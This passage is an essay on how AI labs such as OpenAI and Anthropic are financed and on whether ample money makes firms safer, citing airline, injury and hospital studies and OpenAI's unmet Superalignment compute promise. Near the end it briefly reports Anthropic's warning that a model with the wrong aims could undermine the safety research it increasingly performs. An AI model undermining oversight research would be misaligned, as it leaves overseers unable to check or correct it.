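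The milestones are blacked out in the published contract. GeekWire takes a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a sign that AGI is not among them: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so a payment could still fall due when AGI is reached.

Amazon probably chose to pay, at least at first, rather than being forced to by a secret milestone. Under its contract, *Equity Commitment* (2026), a milestone would have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares within five business days, but it bought only 39% of them in the second quarter. A listing cannot have forced the purchase either, because that duty began only after OpenAI filed its listing papers publicly, and OpenAI had filed only a confidential draft. A milestone can't be ruled out, however, because the contract allows a partial purchase where the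 law permits no more, for example while a regulator is still deciding.

Amazon's contract let it buy OpenAI shares at about $688 each, the price in a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in November, so the shares that cost Amazon $35 billion were by then worth roughly $50 billion. The fixed price explains why Amazon would want the shares, but not why it bought them in the summer when it had until the end of 2028. The holder of a right to buy at a fixed price usually does better to wait, because it keeps its cash and can decline to buy if the value falls. Amazon had less reason than usual to wait, because OpenAI then planned to list within months, which would have forced the purchase anyway. OpenAI was also one of Amazon's biggest customers and needed the money.

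Whether OpenAI had disappointed anyone by July depends on the plan it is measured against, because it seems to be ahead of an old plan and behind some newer ones. In early 2025 it expected 2026 sales of $29.4 billion, and its latest forecast for the year is $35 billion. But ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users seven months later than the company had projected, and Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) mentioned reports of missed financial goals in May.

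The contract also released Amazon from its duty to invest if OpenAI went into bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, or if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended. OpenAI's managers could count on the $35 billion if things went well, but would lose their claim to it just when they most needed a rescue. The written terms are close to the opposite of a soft budget. But Amazon was free to waive its protections, and managers have now seen it pay before it had to. Kornai thought expectations of rescue usually grew out of such experience.

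OpenAI's earlier investors also set conditions, which seem to have worked. PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring* reported in March 2025 that a $40 billion round would shrink by up to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured as an independent for-profit company by the end of the year. Investors in the previous round had been promised their money back if the restructuring took more than two years. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, with its nonprofit parent keeping control. But these conditions concerned legal form, which a lab can change without spending less.

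### Backers with something to sell

A backer that also supplies a lab has reason to refuse it money less often than an ordinary investor does. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of a struggling lab's shares, which turn out to be worth $7 billion. It loses $3 billion on the shares. But if the lab spends the $10 billion renting computers that cost the cloud company $6 billion to provide, the company makes $4 billion on the rent and comes out $1 billion ahead.

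This works only if the computers would otherwise stand idle. If another customer would rent them at the same price, the supplier earns the $4 billion either way, and the rescue loses $3 billion. In 2026 computing was scarce enough for Anthropic to pay a premium for short-term capacity, and sales at Amazon's cloud business grew 39% in the third quarter. So a supplier could have let one lab close without much harm to its sales. Amazon also backs both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if one closed, Amazon could expect to sell some of the freed computing to the other.

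In a slump the incentive would reverse, because a supplier with half-empty data centres has the most to gain from keeping a customer in business, though it would also have the least money to do so. Even in a boom, Amazon's spending exceeded the cash it generated by $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, according to *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026), and its shares fell as much as 7% after it reported the figure.

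Amazon's dealings with OpenAI are consistent with a supplier financing its own sales. Fortune (2025) reported in December that Charles Fitzgerald, a cloud infrastructure investor, thought OpenAI lacked the cash to honour a $38 billion contract with Amazon. Ten weeks later, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of cloud services over eight years and to use Amazon's own chips. The investment would cover 36% of the enlarged commitment.

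Backers may also want to avoid recording losses on shares they already own. On 31 March 2026 Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic, for which it had paid $8 billion, at $74.2 billion. Calcbench's extract from Amazon's accounts shows that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain on part of the holding that quarter because Anthropic's share price had risen. If Anthropic sold shares at a low price, Amazon would have to record a loss, so it has some reason to prop up the next round. Japanese banks kept lending to bad borrowers for a similar reason, but they had to stay above a capital minimum. Amazon has no such requirement, so a loss on its Anthropic shares would be embarrassing at worst.

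### The round that fell short

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion, more than the $110 billion it had asked for. About $3 billion of it came from individuals who bought through their banks, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. In September OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Then technology shares fell, and some investors cut their planned investments, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI IPO Valuation Target Reportedly Trimmed By $150B*. OpenAI lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

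Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reported that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by early November, with the rest due in the following weeks. OpenAI was still looking for the rest at the start of December, and Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that it had given investors more time to decide. Some advisers found an unprecedented lack of interest among wealthy clients, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, and some analysts thought the price might have to fall again. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to the first half of 2027.

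This is the best evidence so far that investors can refuse a leading lab, though they only declined to give OpenAI as much as it wanted and haven't yet had to decide whether to let it close. The lower price hardly hurts OpenAI's owners. To raise $20 billion, they must sell 1.6% of the company at $1.25 trillion, compared with 1.43% at $1.4 trillion. At valuations like these, the price of a round puts little pressure on a lab, and only the amount matters. The target fell by $10 billion, a little less than the $10.9 billion that OpenAI lost in the third quarter before counting pay in shares, which uses no cash. March's $122 billion would cover losses of that size for almost three years, though OpenAI has already spent some of it, and the original plan had SoftBank and Nvidia paying their $60 billion in instalments.

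Most of the known buyers were existing OpenAI investors. SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz, T. Rowe Price and the Emirati fund MGX had all invested in March, and in Dewatripont and Maskin's model existing investors find it hardest to stop. The press named neither Amazon nor Nvidia among the autumn's buyers, although they had promised $80 billion of the March total. Nvidia put $10 billion into Anthropic that same month. A backer with a better use for its money can refuse more easily, and Anthropic's listing gave OpenAI's backers an obvious alternative. Some investors told the Financial Times that the two companies should not have similar valuations when OpenAI was losing so much more.

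The Financial Times expected the largest participant to be a group of Emirati investors that includes the state-backed MGX. This group may care about more than the return on its OpenAI shares. The deal would give OpenAI an option to rent new computing capacity in the region, and a government that wants an AI industry at home can accept a lower return, much as the minister in Maskin's example paid for jobs.

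### When investors leave together

Investors may also refuse a lab mainly because they expect other investors to refuse, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a lab needs $20 billion to finish a model that would then be worth $30 billion, and ten funds can each put in $2 billion. If each fund expects the others to invest, all ten invest and each gets back $3 billion. If each expects the others to refuse, all ten refuse, because $2 billion from one fund alone would be lost on an unfinished model.

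Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, who found that booms produce both more failures and bigger successes, call the danger of such a withdrawal financing risk. In their 2017 model, investors protect themselves against it at a cost. Suppose a project costs 1 to test and 2 more to finish, has a 40% chance of passing the test, and returns 8 if it passes and is finished. Investors who can stop after a failed test expect to make 0.4 × (8 − 2) − 1 = 1.4.

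Now suppose the backers think there is an even chance that nobody will fund such projects by the time the test is over. Their expected profit from paying in stages drops to 0.2. If they instead hand over all 3 at the start, and the firm spends the money whatever the test shows, their expected profit is also 0.4 × 8 − 3 = 0.2. If they think a withdrawal is any more likely than that, they do better to pay everything at the start, but they then lose the chance to stop after a bad test.

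Paying everything at the start hurts a safer project much less. If the project passes the test 90% of the time and returns 3.6, its expected profit falls from 0.44 to 0.24, while the risky project's falls from 1.4 to 0.2. So financing risk does the most damage to the projects that investors most need to be able to abandon.

Very large rounds at AI labs may partly be insurance against a long market slump. Anthropic's cushion of about $249 billion would carry it through one, and Amazon's written promise gave OpenAI some protection as well. Large advance payments look like lax funding from outside, and they do leave backers with fewer occasions to refuse more money, but they don't commit backers to a rescue.

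Investors were choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, though some of what happened looks like a general withdrawal. One of OpenAI's backers told the Financial Times that the company's fundraising had begun amid enthusiasm and met a sharp reversal in the market. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies dominated by technology, had its worst month since March 2025. But money was still available, as Anthropic raised $93.5 billion from the public in November, at a lower valuation than some had hoped for.

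The next time a lab needs money, its backers might not be able to choose whether to provide it. Aswath Damodaran, who teaches finance at New York University, describes Anthropic, OpenAI and their suppliers as closely linked: "If one falls, they drag the others down with them." A market-wide collapse would be a hard budget constraint, but it would close careful labs along with careless ones, so fearing it gives a lab a reason to hoard cash and very little reason to pick its projects well.

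### Labs that ran out

Take-or-pay contracts work like the debt that Jensen recommended for oil companies, because a lab still owes its suppliers when it cannot raise more money. OpenAI has promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft alone, although critics quoted by the Financial Times question how firm some of its commitments are.

Suppliers can also forgive a customer's debts and commitments. In 2024 Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was running out of cash and owed its cloud suppliers about $100 million. When new investors arrived, the suppliers reportedly forgave the debt and released the company from about $300 million of future purchases. A single supplier can agree to this quickly, but when there are several, each would prefer that the others take the loss, as Bolton and Scharfstein's argument about creditors implies. A lab that splits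 its orders among suppliers therefore makes its own budget constraint harder.

Several other firms that raised large sums in the excitement of 2023 did not last as independent companies.

| Firm | Raised in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI (chatbot) | $1.3 billion | In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its models |
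| Adept (software agents) | $350 million | In June 2024 Amazon hired its founders and many of its staff, and licensed its technology |
| Character.AI (chatbot) | $150 million | In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and paid about $2.7 billion, much of it to earlier investors |
| Builder.ai (app building) | $250 million | In May 2025 it became insolvent after a lender seized most of its cash |

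Microsoft was both a shareholder in Builder.ai and one of its cloud suppliers, with unpaid bills to collect, but it let the company fail rather than put in more money. This counts against the idea that suppliers always keep their customers alive, though Builder.ai was a tiny customer for Microsoft and had badly overstated its sales, which would put off any rescuer.

The other three are harder to classify. Nobody kept the firms going in their old form, so in that sense their budgets were hard. But the founders moved to senior jobs at far richer companies, and Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a small gain. Dewatripont and Maskin's theory relies on founders fearing closure, but a well-known AI researcher in 2024 had little reason to fear it. A founder who had watched these deals could reasonably conclude that they would survive failure even if their investors refused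 to put in more money.

These firms were all far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic today. Their backers could write off a few hundred million dollars, and doing so showed many other founders that funding could stop. A backer with $50 billion in one lab would have much more to lose by refusing further money.

### Governments as the last backer

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government guarantee, or "backstop", could make it easier to finance AI chips. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres and that it ought to fail if it could not fix its own mistakes.

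Promises like these are easy to make before a crisis, so Sacks's reason is more useful than his promise. He said the United States had at least five major AI companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A government gains little by rescuing a lab whose customers can switch to another, so its refusal is believable. The argument is weaker if several labs fail together, as Damodaran fears, because there may be no others to replace them.

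In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed that the government take over the two labs if they fail in the financial markets. They think the companies are too valuable to the public to disappear. The government would run the labs' research as national laboratories, and a regulated utility would supply the computing. Executives and investors would get no payout, and researchers' pay would fall towards civil service levels.

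How the prospect of nationalisation affects the labs' behaviour depends on who would gain from it. If shareholders would lose everything, as in a bankruptcy, they have no new reason to gamble. A founder who cares more about the research than the shares might worry less about failure, since the work would go on. Suppliers and lenders could gain the most. Schneier and Sanders do not discuss the labs' contracts, but if the state honoured them, the companies that lend to the labs or build their data centres would have a guarantor, and so less reason to check whether a lab could pay. Cheap credit could then soften the labs' budgets even if no manager hoped for a bailout.

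Chinese state money has already gone into AI labs. In March 2025, investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu within a few weeks, roughly 70% of its adjusted loss for 2024. Chinese cities compete to attract technology companies, and their officials may value an AI lab for reasons that have little to do with profit. But Zhipu was growing when it received the money, so this wasn't a rescue. The state also hasn't saved every Chinese lab. 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, had largely stopped training its own giant models by early 2025. China has so many labs that officials can let some fail, for the reason Sacks gave.

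### A risky option at a rising price

Investors may be making a bet that they understand. Each round buys them a chance at an enormous business and the right to decide whether to invest again once they know more, and they pay more as that chance improves. On this view, later rounds are not bailouts, because the losses were planned.

OpenAI's share price fits this fairly well. The company's valuation rose from $157 billion in October 2024 to $300 billion in spring 2025, $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November. Sales grew too. The valuation was about 36 times annualized sales in March, when the company was taking in about $2 billion a month, and about 31 times in November, based on third-quarter sales of $10 billion.

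When SoftBank rescued WeWork in October 2019, it valued the company at about $8 billion, down from $47 billion in January. It kept supporting WeWork until the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. SoftBank is now one of OpenAI's largest backers, and its record with WeWork gives OpenAI's managers more reason to expect patience than Amazon's contract does.

A rising share price is not conclusive, because existing investors can help set it and profit on paper when it rises. A price that newcomers are willing to pay is better evidence, and the wealthy clients who stayed out of OpenAI's autumn round were newcomers. It would also help to know whether SoftBank and Nvidia could withhold an instalment, and on what grounds. If OpenAI missed a target that everyone knew about beforehand and an investor withheld an instalment, that would show that the conditions are enforced.

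What the labs' managers believe is harder to find out. Amodei's warning that Anthropic could go bankrupt suggests he isn't counting on a rescue, though he also had reason to reassure investors that he was cautious. A lab's behavior after a disappointing funding round is better evidence than its chief executive's statements. Managers who believe their investors will refuse more money will soon cut computing orders or staff, while those who don't will keep spending and ask the same backers for more.

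OpenAI has told investors to expect $105 billion of revenue in 2027, three times this year's forecast. If it takes in only $70 billion, investors holding an option to invest more would offer a lower price for the next round, or nothing, and OpenAI would have to shrink its plans. Its budget would be soft if SoftBank or Amazon paid the old price anyway and OpenAI had spent all year expecting them to.

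## Do firms with easier money run more safely?

If OpenAI had to shrink its plans, safety work would be an obvious candidate for cuts because it brings in little revenue in the short term. So there is good reason to fear that a lab short of money will be less careful, but it doesn't follow that a lab with plenty of money will be more careful. Suppose Tern runs low on cash and dismisses the team that looks for rare software faults. A few million dollars would save the team, but a further $50 million might go entirely on salespeople.

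Research on airlines, workplaces and hospitals bears on whether a shortage of money harms safety and whether spare money improves it. If only a shortage matters, safety should improve as a struggling firm gets more money, then level off. If spare money also helps, safety should keep improving.

### Airlines with thin margins

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared accidents with profits at 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She counted as an accident any event that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, had about 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. At early 1980s rates, that is 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42.

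Rose used the previous year's profit because an accident would lower profit in the year it happened. A harder problem is that good managers may be better at both making money and preventing accidents. She compared each airline with its own long-run average, which removes any lasting difference in management, and the link between profit and safety became stronger. The estimates are still imprecise because the average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years.

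The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. Among the 15 with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, the same rise in margin went with roughly 15–20% fewer accidents, while Rose found no clear effect at the six largest. Accidents are too rare to prove that the groups differ, so she also looked at incidents, meaning hazards that did no serious damage, at 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. Each extra point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2–3% fewer at medium-sized ones. The largest airlines reported slightly more incidents after profitable years, but this may only mean that they disclosed a larger share of them.

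Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the US Federal Aviation Administration may supervise them more closely. The small airlines were also losing money on average in the 1980s data. Her study therefore supports the claim that a shortage of money harms safety, but gives little reason to think that an airline that already has enough money becomes safer when it earns more.

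*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) cites two later airline studies that also support the shortage claim. Dionne and colleagues (1997) found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and arrived on time less often. Mishandled baggage is a service problem rather than a safety one, but passengers notice it at once and can book elsewhere next time. If distressed airlines neglect even baggage handling, they may neglect safety work that passengers can't see at least as much.

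Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 fits less well. According to BYU, the university that publicised the work, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit target. A shortage of money cannot explain why airlines in deep financial trouble were safer. One possible explanation is that managers slightly short of a target can reach it by putting off maintenance, while those far short would still miss it.

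Caskey and Ozel found something similar in workplace injuries. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that companies that barely met or just exceeded analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them. So pressure to reach a target may make a firm less safe even when it has plenty of cash. Anthropic, now a listed company, faces that pressure every quarter despite its large cash cushion.

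### Debt, windfalls and injuries at work

Cohn and Wardlaw's study matches 2,251 American companies with injury records from about 25,000 of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. Employers recorded roughly four injuries a year for every 100 employees. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries at the same workplace were 5.6% higher the next year. Injuries were not linked to a company's later debt, so they do not seem to have caused the borrowing.

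Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but when Cohn and Wardlaw followed individual workplaces over time, injuries did not measurably fall as a company's cash grew. This counts against the claim that spare money makes companies safer. The cash-rich companies were probably safer for other reasons.

To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 the United States briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze when some companies had large debts to refinance. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers more to spend on their other businesses. A gain in cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets reduced injuries by 8.7% in the tax case and 8.4% in the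 oil case, and an equal loss raised injuries by 11.9% in the credit freeze.

The companies hit by the credit freeze already differed from their comparison group before it, and the oil group contains only 19 companies. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a hidden factor would have to produce the same result in three unrelated events. This is a fair defence of the direction of the effect, but not of its size.

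Two of the three events were windfalls, but the extra money mostly helped companies whose debts had left them short of money. Cohn and Wardlaw's estimates imply that the tax windfall reduced injuries by 10–17% at a company whose debts equalled half its assets. The benefit disappears once debts fall to 10% of assets in one of their statistical models and to 27% in the other.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found the same pattern in product recalls. Companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Two of their tests use sudden falls in a whole industry's cash flow, which no single company could have caused. Recall data may understate the gap, because a company often has to admit the fault itself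 and a struggling company may put that off. The study supports the shortage claim but does not test what happens when a financially sound company gets richer.

Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found that firms with more debt broke fewer safety rules, which fits Jensen's argument that debt makes managers more disciplined. Cohn and Wardlaw answer that the sample was small and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways inspectors do not penalise.

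Lenders can also create a shortage deliberately. Loan contracts usually contain covenants, such as a limit on debt relative to profit, and if a company breaks one, the lender can demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that the resulting pressure to cut costs leads to more injuries and illnesses among rank-and-file employees. Earlier research had stressed the benefits of such monitoring. A hard budget may make managers drop bad projects, as the theory of soft budgets predicts, but also neglect maintenance.

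### Hospitals that were unlikely to close

Shen and Eggleston (2009), in *The effect of soft budget constraints on access and quality*, tried to measure soft budgets directly. In their model, a hospital manager can cut costs, which may harm patients, and can also find ways to improve care. A soft budget weakens the incentive to do either. Suppose cost-cutting lowers the quality of care by 5 points and new ideas raise it by 3, for a net loss of 2. A soft budget that halves both effects reduces the loss to 1. If cost-cutting lowers quality by only 1 point, the same soft budget reduces the gain from 2 to 1. Soft budgets therefore protect patients only where cost-cutting does a lot of harm that a contract can't prevent.

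To test this, they estimated each American general hospital's yearly chance of closing from its finances, size, local tax base and other features, and treated a low chance as a sign of a soft budget. They divided the hospitals into five groups. The table compares the groups by deaths among elderly heart-attack patients from 1994 to 2004, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and by the risk that a hospital would close an unprofitable service between 1990 and 2005.

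| Softness of budget | Heart-attack deaths within 30 days | Risk of closing outpatient addiction treatment | Risk of closing the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest fifth | Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second fifth | 0.5 points lower | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Middle fifth | 0.9 points lower | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Fourth fifth | 1.0 points lower | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Softest fifth | 1.0 points lower | 0.52 | 0.52 |

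Nearly all the reduction in deaths comes between the hardest fifth of hospitals and the middle fifth. Hospitals in the hardest fifth were losing 11% of their revenue on average, so a shortage of money seems to have caused the harm. The likelihood of closing addiction treatment, however, kept falling through to the softest fifth. This is the strongest sign in any of these studies that money beyond need pays for something, in this case a service that lost money.

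High profits did not have the same effect. The most profitable fifth of hospitals closed addiction and HIV/AIDS services about one and a half times as often as the least profitable fifth. Dropping the services may have helped make those hospitals profitable, but the result at least shows that being able to afford a service did not lead a hospital to keep it.

Shen and Eggleston's measure differs slightly from Kornai's idea of a soft budget. It counts a big, profitable hospital as soft because the hospital is unlikely to close, even if nobody would rescue it. The benefits may therefore come from any kind of security, including a strong market position. Shen and Eggleston also admit that little in their data varies independently of the hospitals themselves.

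The aims of managers and owners also seem to matter. Eggleston and Shen (2011), in *Soft budget constraints and ownership*, found that among hospitals with equally soft budgets, for-profit ones dropped unprofitable services more often and had higher death rates. In the 2009 study, heart-attack deaths were about 1 point higher at for-profit hospitals than at non-profit ones, a gap as large as the one between hospitals with the hardest and softest budgets. But government hospitals did nearly as badly as for-profit ones, so the pursuit of profit can't be the whole explanation.

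### Why spare cash leaves outsiders exposed

Clinics buy Tern's software, but patients suffer when a fault loses an appointment and delays a diagnosis. Suppose Tern bears 30% of the harm its faults cause, through refunds, lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. It can hire up to four groups of testers, at $1 million a year per group.

| Group of testers | Yearly cost | Harm it prevents | What Tern saves |
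|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1m | $8m | $2.4m |
| Second | $1m | $4m | $1.2m |
| Third | $1m | $2m | $0.6m |
| Fourth | $1m | $0.5m | $0.15m |

If Tern seeks only profit, it hires two groups. A third would prevent $2 million of harm for $1 million, which would be a net benefit to society, but Tern would lose $0.4 million a year on it. If Tern can afford only one group, more money lets it hire the second, and most of the airline and injury studies detect this effect. Money beyond that does not lead it to hire a third. In general, however much spare cash it has, a firm that bears a share s of the harm stops when its next dollar of safety spending prevents only 1/s dollars of harm, here about $3.33.

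Tern would hire the third group if a court made it pay for more than half of the harm, or if a regulator required it to. Managers who care about patients might also hire the group and accept the loss. Slack matters in that case, because they need $0.4 million that nobody else can claim, but it doesn't give them the motive. The hospital evidence fits this reasonably well, since hospitals with secure finances kept more unprofitable services, but for-profit hospitals kept fewer than others with the same level of financial security.

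The best counterargument is that a richer firm has more to lose. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm, and the courts would make its maker pay for all of it. A firm worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, so removing the risk is worth at most $20 million a year to its owners. For a firm worth $10 billion, it is worth $100 million. Wealth can therefore make a firm more careful, as long as no backer would cover the loss. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, so its shareholders have a lot to lose. But the argument fails for harm that the courts can't trace to the lab, or that exceeds the lab's value.

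### From airlines to AI labs

Rose could compare accidents per million flights, and Cohn and Wardlaw injuries per hour worked, because the authorities collected the figures. Accidents also prompt spending. After three fatal accidents at one plant between 1971 and 1988, the aluminium company Alcoa spent $4 million on safety improvements there in one year. Researchers have no comparable accident rate for AI labs, which would need an agreed definition of an accident and a measure of how many chances there were for one to happen. A lab might therefore see no change for years after cutting its safety work, and might have nothing to show investors for increasing it.

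Federal Aviation Administration rules also limit how far airlines can cut costs, even when they are losing money, so Rose's 7.4% reflects only the cuts that the rules and inspectors did not prevent. AI labs face fewer binding rules on product testing, so a shortage of money could do more damage there than these studies suggest.

The people at risk in these studies could also make the firm pay something. Workers in dangerous jobs tend to demand higher wages, and insurers raise premiums. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, very roughly, that each injury costs a company about $99,000 in market value. These costs gave companies a reason to prevent injuries, and money helped when they could not otherwise afford to. Someone harmed by a criminal's use of an AI model may never have been the lab's customer, and so may have no similar way to make it pay. The studies apply fairly well to failures that drive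 away a lab's own customers, and suggest that money helps mainly until the lab is out of financial danger. None of them measures harm to outsiders separately.

A company's total funds may also be a poor guide to what its safety staff can spend. In 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. Safety specialists told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets, which head office sets, often kept them from taking precautions. An AI lab with plenty of cash may still be short of computing capacity, and its safety researchers must compete for that capacity with the teams that train and sell models.

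## What have AI labs given up for safety when money was easy and when it was tight?

No major AI lab is known to publish a full safety budget, which would cover the staff, computing and money used to make AI systems safe, plus the revenue lost by delaying or withholding models. Anthropic's prospectus details its costs, but press reports on it mention no such figure. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* puts computing at $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating costs for 2025 and gives no separate figure for safety.

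### What outsiders can count

Outsiders have to rely on proxies, and the simplest is the number of people working on safety. Labs rarely disclose that number, and they can change it by moving people between teams. When OpenAI disbanded its main long-term safety team in 2024, it reassigned about 25 people, some of whom presumably went on doing similar work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi. No known public count shows how many of them, or of OpenAI's staff, worked on safety, or whether the number rose or fell that autumn.

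Staff numbers are also a weaker measure of safety work as AI models take over part of it. *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a paper published by the University of Cambridge, which found that Anthropic's AI systems completed 1% of its in-house research and development with only high-level supervision at the start of a five-month period, and 26% by August. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models increasingly do its safety research too, and that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that research. A safety team could therefore get more done with fewer people, or add people and still understand less of what its models do.

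The share of computing that goes to safety depends on what a lab counts as safety. Stopping a model from lying to paying customers is safety work, but a lab would do it anyway to keep the customers. Delays are easier to see, but a lab that announces one seldom says when the model would otherwise have been ready, and it looks better if it attributes the delay to caution rather than bugs.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic got C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C− and Meta D. The grades are based largely on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a lab that wrote good policies and ignored them could score well. Still, Meta, which made a profit of over $60 billion in 2024, scored below two labs that depended on investors'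 money, so being able to pay for safety work was evidently not enough to earn a good grade.

### A fifth of the computing

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Money was easy, since Microsoft had reportedly agreed that January to invest about $10 billion. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

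OpenAI's promise covered only the computing capacity it had already secured, so it would not grow as the company bought more. For example, if a lab promises 20 of the 100 units of computing it has secured to safety over four years, and ends up using 1,000 units in that time, it can keep its promise with 2% of its computing.

OpenAI does not seem to have given its Superalignment team the computing power it promised, which was 20% over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never got anything close to that amount. One of them said OpenAI never explained how to count it. The promise could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Tech Brew's summary of a later New Yorker investigation puts the team's share at about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.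 A schedule that left most of the computing to the end could have started like that, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months into the four years.

The team was short of chips even though OpenAI had plenty of investors' money. The company set its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between, but Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Most of the sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and staff forced his return. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, had voted to fire Altman and never went back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to get it chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start.

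This fits Cyert and March's description of a firm as a coalition. Investors' money created slack at OpenAI, and the groups with the most bargaining power got to use it. More money would have helped the safety team only if the other teams had run out of uses for chips first, which rarely happens to teams that train ever larger models.

Leike resigned that May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to put more effort into testing the models under development and less into theories about future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the team's researchers into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the argument for the move seriously but thought critics had good reason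 to doubt whether safety would get enough priority at OpenAI.

At least six other safety researchers had left OpenAI in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle very advanced AI responsibly. Others may have kept quiet for financial reasons, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Some of Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing theirs. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. While such a clause exists, former staff who criticise a lab risk losing more money each time its valuation rises.

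### A lab with nothing to sell

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until its one product was ready. The founders said this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors put in $1 billion that September, and by April 2025 they reportedly valued the company at about $32 billion. It is the clearest example of a lab using outside capital to operate without customers. Its researchers do not have to compete for chips with a team preparing a product launch.

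Outsiders cannot tell how the company uses that freedom. Its founders also said they would advance their systems' capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, so investors' money pays for both, and the company does not publish the split. By the definition above, all the revenue it might have earned from sales counts as safety spending, which is an enormous amount, though a lab that sold nothing because its models were poor would look much the same.

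Investors who bought into Safe Superintelligence at a $32 billion valuation, when it had no revenue, must expect a very large payoff eventually, and the longer the work takes, the more funding rounds the company will need. In a November 2025 podcast interview, Sutskever said the plan to release nothing until the work was finished might change, partly because the work could take a long time and because there was value in people seeing powerful AI in use.

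### What Anthropic's caution has cost it

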